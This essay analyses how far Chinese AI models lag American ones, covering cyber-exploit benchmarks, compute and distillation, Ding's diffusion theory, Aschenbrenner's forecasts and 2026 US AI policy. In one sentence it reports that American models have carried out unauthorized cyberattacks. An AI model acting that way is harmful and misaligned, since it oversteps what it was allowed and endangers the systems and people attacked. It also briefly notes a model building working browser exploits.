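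In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint test of Kimi K3 on one kind of hard work, hacking (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its ExploitBench portion measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Yet Raschka had put the same model only 95 days behind on general ability.

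Other researchers have estimated the lag in months, which a difference in percentages doesn't show. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated six to seven months for GLM-5.3, using a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. In May, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The estimates for the Chinese models are at the lower end of what he said.

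A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. In an Epoch test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka warned that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The American lead is therefore probably longer than the public figures suggest, unless Chinese labs are holding back just as much. If American companies delay more releases for safety reasons, the lag between public models will also shrink without any progress in China.

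### DeepSeek R1 and the charge of complacency

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, it worked through a problem at length before answering, and anyone could download it. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. On January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company at the time.

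Much of the alarm was about DeepSeek's statement that training V3, the model beneath R1, cost about $5.6 million, which many people took for the price of matching OpenAI. The figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research, failed experiments, salaries or chip purchases. R1 also scored slightly below o1 on Epoch's index, 139.3 to 142.3, although it beat o1-preview, which OpenAI had released 130 days before R1. According to SemiAnalysis, people did not use R1 for economically valuable work, though they later used GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 for it.

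Gregory and Hammond charged that Americans had underrated China, and the record supports them on this. DeepSeek had matched GPT-4 with an open-weight model eight months before R1, and V3 had already scored 136.5. R1 was a further step on that path, so the shock is better explained by how few people had been following Chinese models than by a sudden leap. The stock market's response is weaker evidence for their charge, since investors were mainly reacting to the idea that good models might need fewer chips.

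It is much harder to show that the China AI hype critique caused this complacency. "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" could have reassured people, since it appeared in a leading foreign policy magazine, put China "years" behind and gave several reasons to expect the lag to last. But investors and journalists had other grounds for confidence, including the failure of Ernie Bot's launch and the restrictions on chips. The US government did not relax. In October 2023, four months after the essay, it tightened the chip rules and barred sales of the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3.

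Ding had also made a more careful claim in 2019, that China was not poised to overtake the United States, and it has held up. A Chinese model four months behind is consistent with that claim, but it gave people who believed the 2023 estimate a reason to be surprised.

### Chips, compute and copying

The essay argued that Chinese AI depended on American chips and research. The gap in chips is still very large. According to Bogaart and her colleagues' summary of Epoch's import data, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

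Yet Chinese labs have matched older American models with far less compute. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many, and scored more than ten points higher. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a quarter of GPT-4's total. Reaching a known level later takes less compute, because methods improve and the first lab has shown what works, so these figures don't prove that Chinese labs are more efficient than American labs of the same date. Still, a seven-to-one disadvantage in chips need not produce a lag of years. It may do more harm to experiments and to serving users, which also require compute.

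Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, is another way to save compute. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

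In November 2026, the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed US official said that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation can explain why a lab follows quickly, but it explains new methods less well. Moonshot, for example, changed how the layers of a network pass information to one another, and matched the performance of a standard design with 20% less training compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored slightly above three of the four leading American models at its launch, which would be hard to do by imitation alone. But nobody has measured how good these models would be without distillation,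 and the lag could grow if American companies managed to block it. The essay's claim of dependence holds for chips and partly for data, but it was a poor basis for predicting how long China would take to catch up.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

Ding had meanwhile developed a different reason to doubt that China was about to dominate. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that national power depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, than on inventing the technology first. This applies to "general-purpose" technologies such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity in many industries, but only over decades. A country benefits most if it has many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses, and close links between universities and firms.

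He uses historical cases to contrast this with the view that countries rise by dominating the newest industries. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical engineering more widely and overtook Britain as the leading economy. Japan led in parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, but American firms made wider use of computers, and Japan never overtook the United States.

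Ding applied the idea to China in *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023). He split the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking, into those that measure the creation of new technology and those that measure its spread. China ranked about 14th on average for creation but about 47th for spread. He compared China with the Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements misled observers about its economy because its industries were slow to adopt new technology.

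The ranking covers technology in general and predates the chatbot boom, so it can't show how well China adopts AI. Averaging ranks also hides the fields in which China adopts technology quickly. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China's internet registry, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. But Ding's theory concerns whether institutions such as factories and hospitals reorganize around AI, which the number of chatbot users doesn't measure. The government's AI+ Initiative suggests that officials also think they must push diffusion.

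The popularity of Chinese models abroad is even weaker evidence against a deficit. Axios reports that American companies are turning to open-weight models because they can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. By Ding's reasoning, an American firm that runs a Chinese model spreads AI through the American economy.

Ding, Toner and Xiao do not appear to have publicly withdrawn their estimate of two to three years. Ding's work on diffusion makes the estimate less important to his position, because a country could match the best model within weeks and still gain little from it. But that work doesn't show that the estimate was right, and it gives no reassurance to people who worry mainly about a single dangerous capability, such as hacking, that a few people could use before AI spreads through the economy.

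## What follows for American policy, according to the critics and the hawks?

Ding, Toner and Xiao wrote *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* partly to answer a warning from technology executives. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that "a peril" of regulation was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The same month Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, said the United States was in "a relatively precarious position" and had to move fastest. Eric Schmidt had said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". According to a fuller quotation in *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter from Navigating AI Risks, Schmidt preferred to wait "until something bad happens" and then work out the rules.

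### The 2023 essay's argument

The reply to these warnings had four steps:

1. Chinese LLMs were at least two or three years behind American ones.
2. The causes would remain whatever Congress did, because they lay in China's reliance on foreign research and chips, its censorship and its weak economy.
3. Well-designed rules need not slow American companies much, and might not slow them at all.
4. Fear of China should therefore not stop the United States from regulating AI.

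Ding, Toner and Xiao wanted Congress to give legal force to the main points of two voluntary documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They left open which agency should enforce the law, what outside auditors should do and who should be liable for harm.

The first step's estimate of China's lag was too high, since the lag has been a matter of months. But the second step included a claim that doesn't depend on that estimate. Ding, Toner and Xiao compared Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. If they were right, American rules that slowed American labs would slow Chinese ones too. A cyclist in a slipstream can stay right behind the leader, though, so the comparison is a reason to doubt that China would pass the United States, but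 not to expect it to remain years behind.

They gave little evidence for the third step, but Navigating AI Risks offers some from other industries. After Congress limited cardholders' liability for fraud in 1974, payment companies built one of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud. Car safety rules led to airbags and antilock brakes. These cases show that regulation can push companies toward useful inventions, but they don't show that a particular AI law would cost little.

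Ding, Toner and Xiao also drew an analogy with the Cold War, when inflated estimates of Soviet strength led American officials to make policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. The analogy fits the excitement over WuDao 2.0's parameter count better than it fits the main hawkish argument, because most hawks feared that China would overtake the United States, not that it already had. Another difference is that Soviet missiles were hidden, whereas anyone can download and test most of the leading Chinese models.

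### The commission's case for spending

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had been much more alarmed two years earlier. In the letter that opens its *Final Report*, Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The commissioners wrote in the executive summary that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States within a decade "if current trends do not change".

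They recommended $40 billion for federal AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion to rebuild American chip-making. They also wanted a technology council led by the vice president, easier immigration for skilled workers, and export controls that would help keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

Schmidt and Work's description of China as a "peer" is closer to Ding's view than it sounds. Their letter did not specify which areas they meant, and Ding too had found China strong in facial recognition. But "peer" was a poor description of China's position in language models, where no Chinese lab had yet matched GPT-3.

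The forecast is harder to judge because its decade runs until 2031 and the trends did change. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission, was among the people behind the export controls. If China is still behind in 2031, the commissioners can say this is because the United States took their advice.

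The commissioners also called for safeguards, including better testing of government AI systems, protection of privacy and civil liberties, and a way for people to seek redress when government AI harms them. They wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, but they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Nearly all of these recommendations concern the government's own use of AI. The executive summary contains no general plan for regulating commercial products, the subject of the 2023 essay, so a reader could accept both sets of recommendations.

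Schmidt was more hostile to regulation than the commission's report. He repeated his objections in October 2022, when the White House published its Blueprint. His position on racing became more complicated in March 2025, when he, Wang and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* against a government crash program to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans at most intellectual work). They thought China would see such a program as a threat and might try to sabotage it.

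### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Aschenbrenner agreed with much of the 2023 essay's description of Chinese models. In *Situational Awareness*, published a year later, he rated them as at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs and noted that Yi-34B had nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2. But he called this "merely a prelude" and expected the Chinese government to make an extraordinary effort once it understood what AGI would mean. He compared people who dismissed China to those who had dismissed Google when ChatGPT came out.

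Aschenbrenner's argument rests on the military value of superintelligence. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31, because its weapons were decades more advanced. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, since automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in a few years. If AI systems took over AI research and improved very quickly, a lead of months might be enough. This is his deepest disagreement with Ding, who holds that general-purpose technologies take decades to change the balance of power. If Ding is right, there is little reason to fear a Chinese lead of a few months.

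Aschenbrenner made four predictions about how China could catch up.

**Chips.** He argued that China could build enough AI chips with 7-nanometer technology, the generation Nvidia used for its A100. Huawei's 910B chip cost about $17,000 and performed like an A100, while Nvidia's newer H100 was about three times as fast and cost $20,000 to $25,000. At the middle of that range, Nvidia's advantage in performance per dollar was

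(3 / 22,500) ÷ (1 / 17,000) ≈ 2.3

He reasoned that a rich state could pay that penalty, but acknowledged that nobody knew how many such chips China could make. Quantity has turned out to matter more than price, given that China still has only a small share of the world's AI computing power. Smuggling also suggests that Chinese buyers still want American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing in early December 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

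Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. But China has not built more computing power than the United States, which suggests that chips have limited it more than electricity has so far.

**Algorithms.** He thought that better methods might soon be worth as much to American labs as a cluster 10 or 100 times larger, but that China could easily steal them because the labs' security was poor. Little public evidence of such theft has appeared, though successful espionage could stay secret for years. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets, but those secrets concerned the company's AI chips and the systems that run them. The best-documented form of copying is distillation, which requires no break-in.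 Chinese labs have also developed useful methods of their own, which he did not foresee.

A national effort on the scale he described has not happened. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

Chinese models have become much more competitive, as Aschenbrenner warned, but mostly without the state mobilization, giant clusters or stolen secrets he expected to make that possible. He was right that China's position in 2024 was a bad guide to the future. His case for better security at American labs is weaker, because it would not have prevented most of China's known progress. But his forecasts run beyond 2026, and a later Chinese effort could still look like the one he described.

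### What a lead of months can buy

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the United States would have time to work on safety. He imagined a six-month delay at a critical moment, or moving a large share of computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. He considered a treaty "fanciful" while the race was close, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Once American victory was certain, he proposed that the United States offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety rules.

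Ding, Toner and Xiao also thought the American lead gave regulators "a position of strength". Both sides therefore believed that a lead leaves room for caution. But Ding, Toner and Xiao wanted to regulate at once, to deal with harms from existing systems as well as future ones, while Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the lead until AI became far more dangerous.

The table shows what remains of a lead after a delay, if Chinese labs keep the same pace. Aschenbrenner called a 24-month lead healthy, and that is also the low end of the 2023 essay's estimate. Seven months is Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025, and four months is its average for open-weight models in 2026. Thirty days is the longest government review under the current voluntary system.

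| Lead before the delay | After a 30-day delay | After a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 23 months | 18 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 3 months | China leads by 2 months |

A lead of months is long enough to absorb the delays from testing, reporting and liability rules, but not a long pause. The essay's conclusion therefore still holds for the kind of law it proposed. Even the 30-day column overstates the delay, because a lab can train its next model while the government tests the last one, so the delays need not add up. A rule that slowed research itself would reduce the lead more. If it cut the pace of American progress by 10%, the United States would lose 1.2 months of progress every year and use up a seven-month lead in about six years.

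The table may also be too pessimistic about longer delays. Chinese labs cannot distill a model that Americans have not released, so holding one back could slow them too. An article in Lawfare made a related argument against racing, that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a country that rushes ahead often speeds up its rivals.

Some of the case for regulation doesn't depend on an American lead. An unsafe American model can damage an American hospital's computers whichever country is ahead, and American models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. The size of the lead hardly matters if a rule puts little burden on developers, but if the burden is heavy, lawmakers have to weigh the harm the rule prevents against the value of staying ahead, which people also disagree about. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, asks race advocates what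 the United States would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal he would offer China, but it requires a much longer lead than the present one.

A short lag does create a different problem for regulators. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model six months later, an American rule that keeps dangerous hacking or biological abilities away from criminals protects people for only about that long. Rules on how American companies test and secure their own models don't have this weakness, but rules meant to keep an ability out of circulation would work much better with China's agreement.

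### Is China racing to AGI?

Some critics go further than Ding and deny that the race exists in the form the hawks describe. In his Wire China essay *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that China was pursuing long-term development while American companies pursued superintelligence. He has called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could provoke such a race.

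An article in Transformer, based on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, sets out much of the evidence for this view. China's AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, and several prominent scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. The rhetoric of a race has also done harm. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that America's stated aim of "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

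But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Transformer answers that they spend far less than American companies, and notes that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison leaves out Alibaba, which can pay for AI from its other businesses. Chinese models have also arrived within months of American ones despite the lower spending. The absence of a Chinese state project proves little about whether there is a race, because the US government doesn't have one either. American companies are racing on their own, and Chinese companies can do the same as long as their government allows it.

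The evidence supports a narrower claim, that Beijing is not running a crash program to reach AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, before which Ding had testified in 2019, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation to Congress. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare". The claim matters a great deal for this proposal, because if China has no such program, an American one could prompt it to start one. It matters less for decisions about safety testing, which depend on how close Chinese models are to American ones, not on why their developers built them.

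### The China argument in American politics

Technology companies used China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling "behind Chinese competitors". In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI" on a website they set up with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how people used them, so it is hard to say how much the warnings about China influenced him.

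President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved the decision right because Biden had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But China already had stricter rules, and R1 shows that a company can catch up quickly under them. That is closer to the 2023 essay's third step than to Sacks's argument.

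That July, CIO Dive reported, Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". But hawks who agreed that the United States must win disagreed about whether to sell chips to China. Aschenbrenner had praised the export controls, while Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, wanted the world to run on American technology and thought it better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to develop its own.

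Federal policy shifted in 2026, mainly because of American models' capabilities. Anthropic had at first refused to release Mythos, a model that could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. On June 2 Trump signed an order under which companies may give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) called this an "about-face" from a hands-off policy that the administration had justified by citing the race with China.

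The change was limited. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell 2026) reported that Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives. The final order rules out mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In its opening lines, Trump still credits America's lead to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But the administration was also willing to use compulsion. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend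 foreign access to two models, and the company had to take both offline for more than two weeks.

Congress has considered stronger rules. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

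Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports that Senator Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership, wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and tighter export controls. Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation that would keep America "at the forefront of innovation". Senator John Hickenlooper's letter to Van Hollen and Schumer (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) asks for outside evaluation and clear rules for AI companies, and does not mention China. Any bill the new Congress passes in 2027 will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
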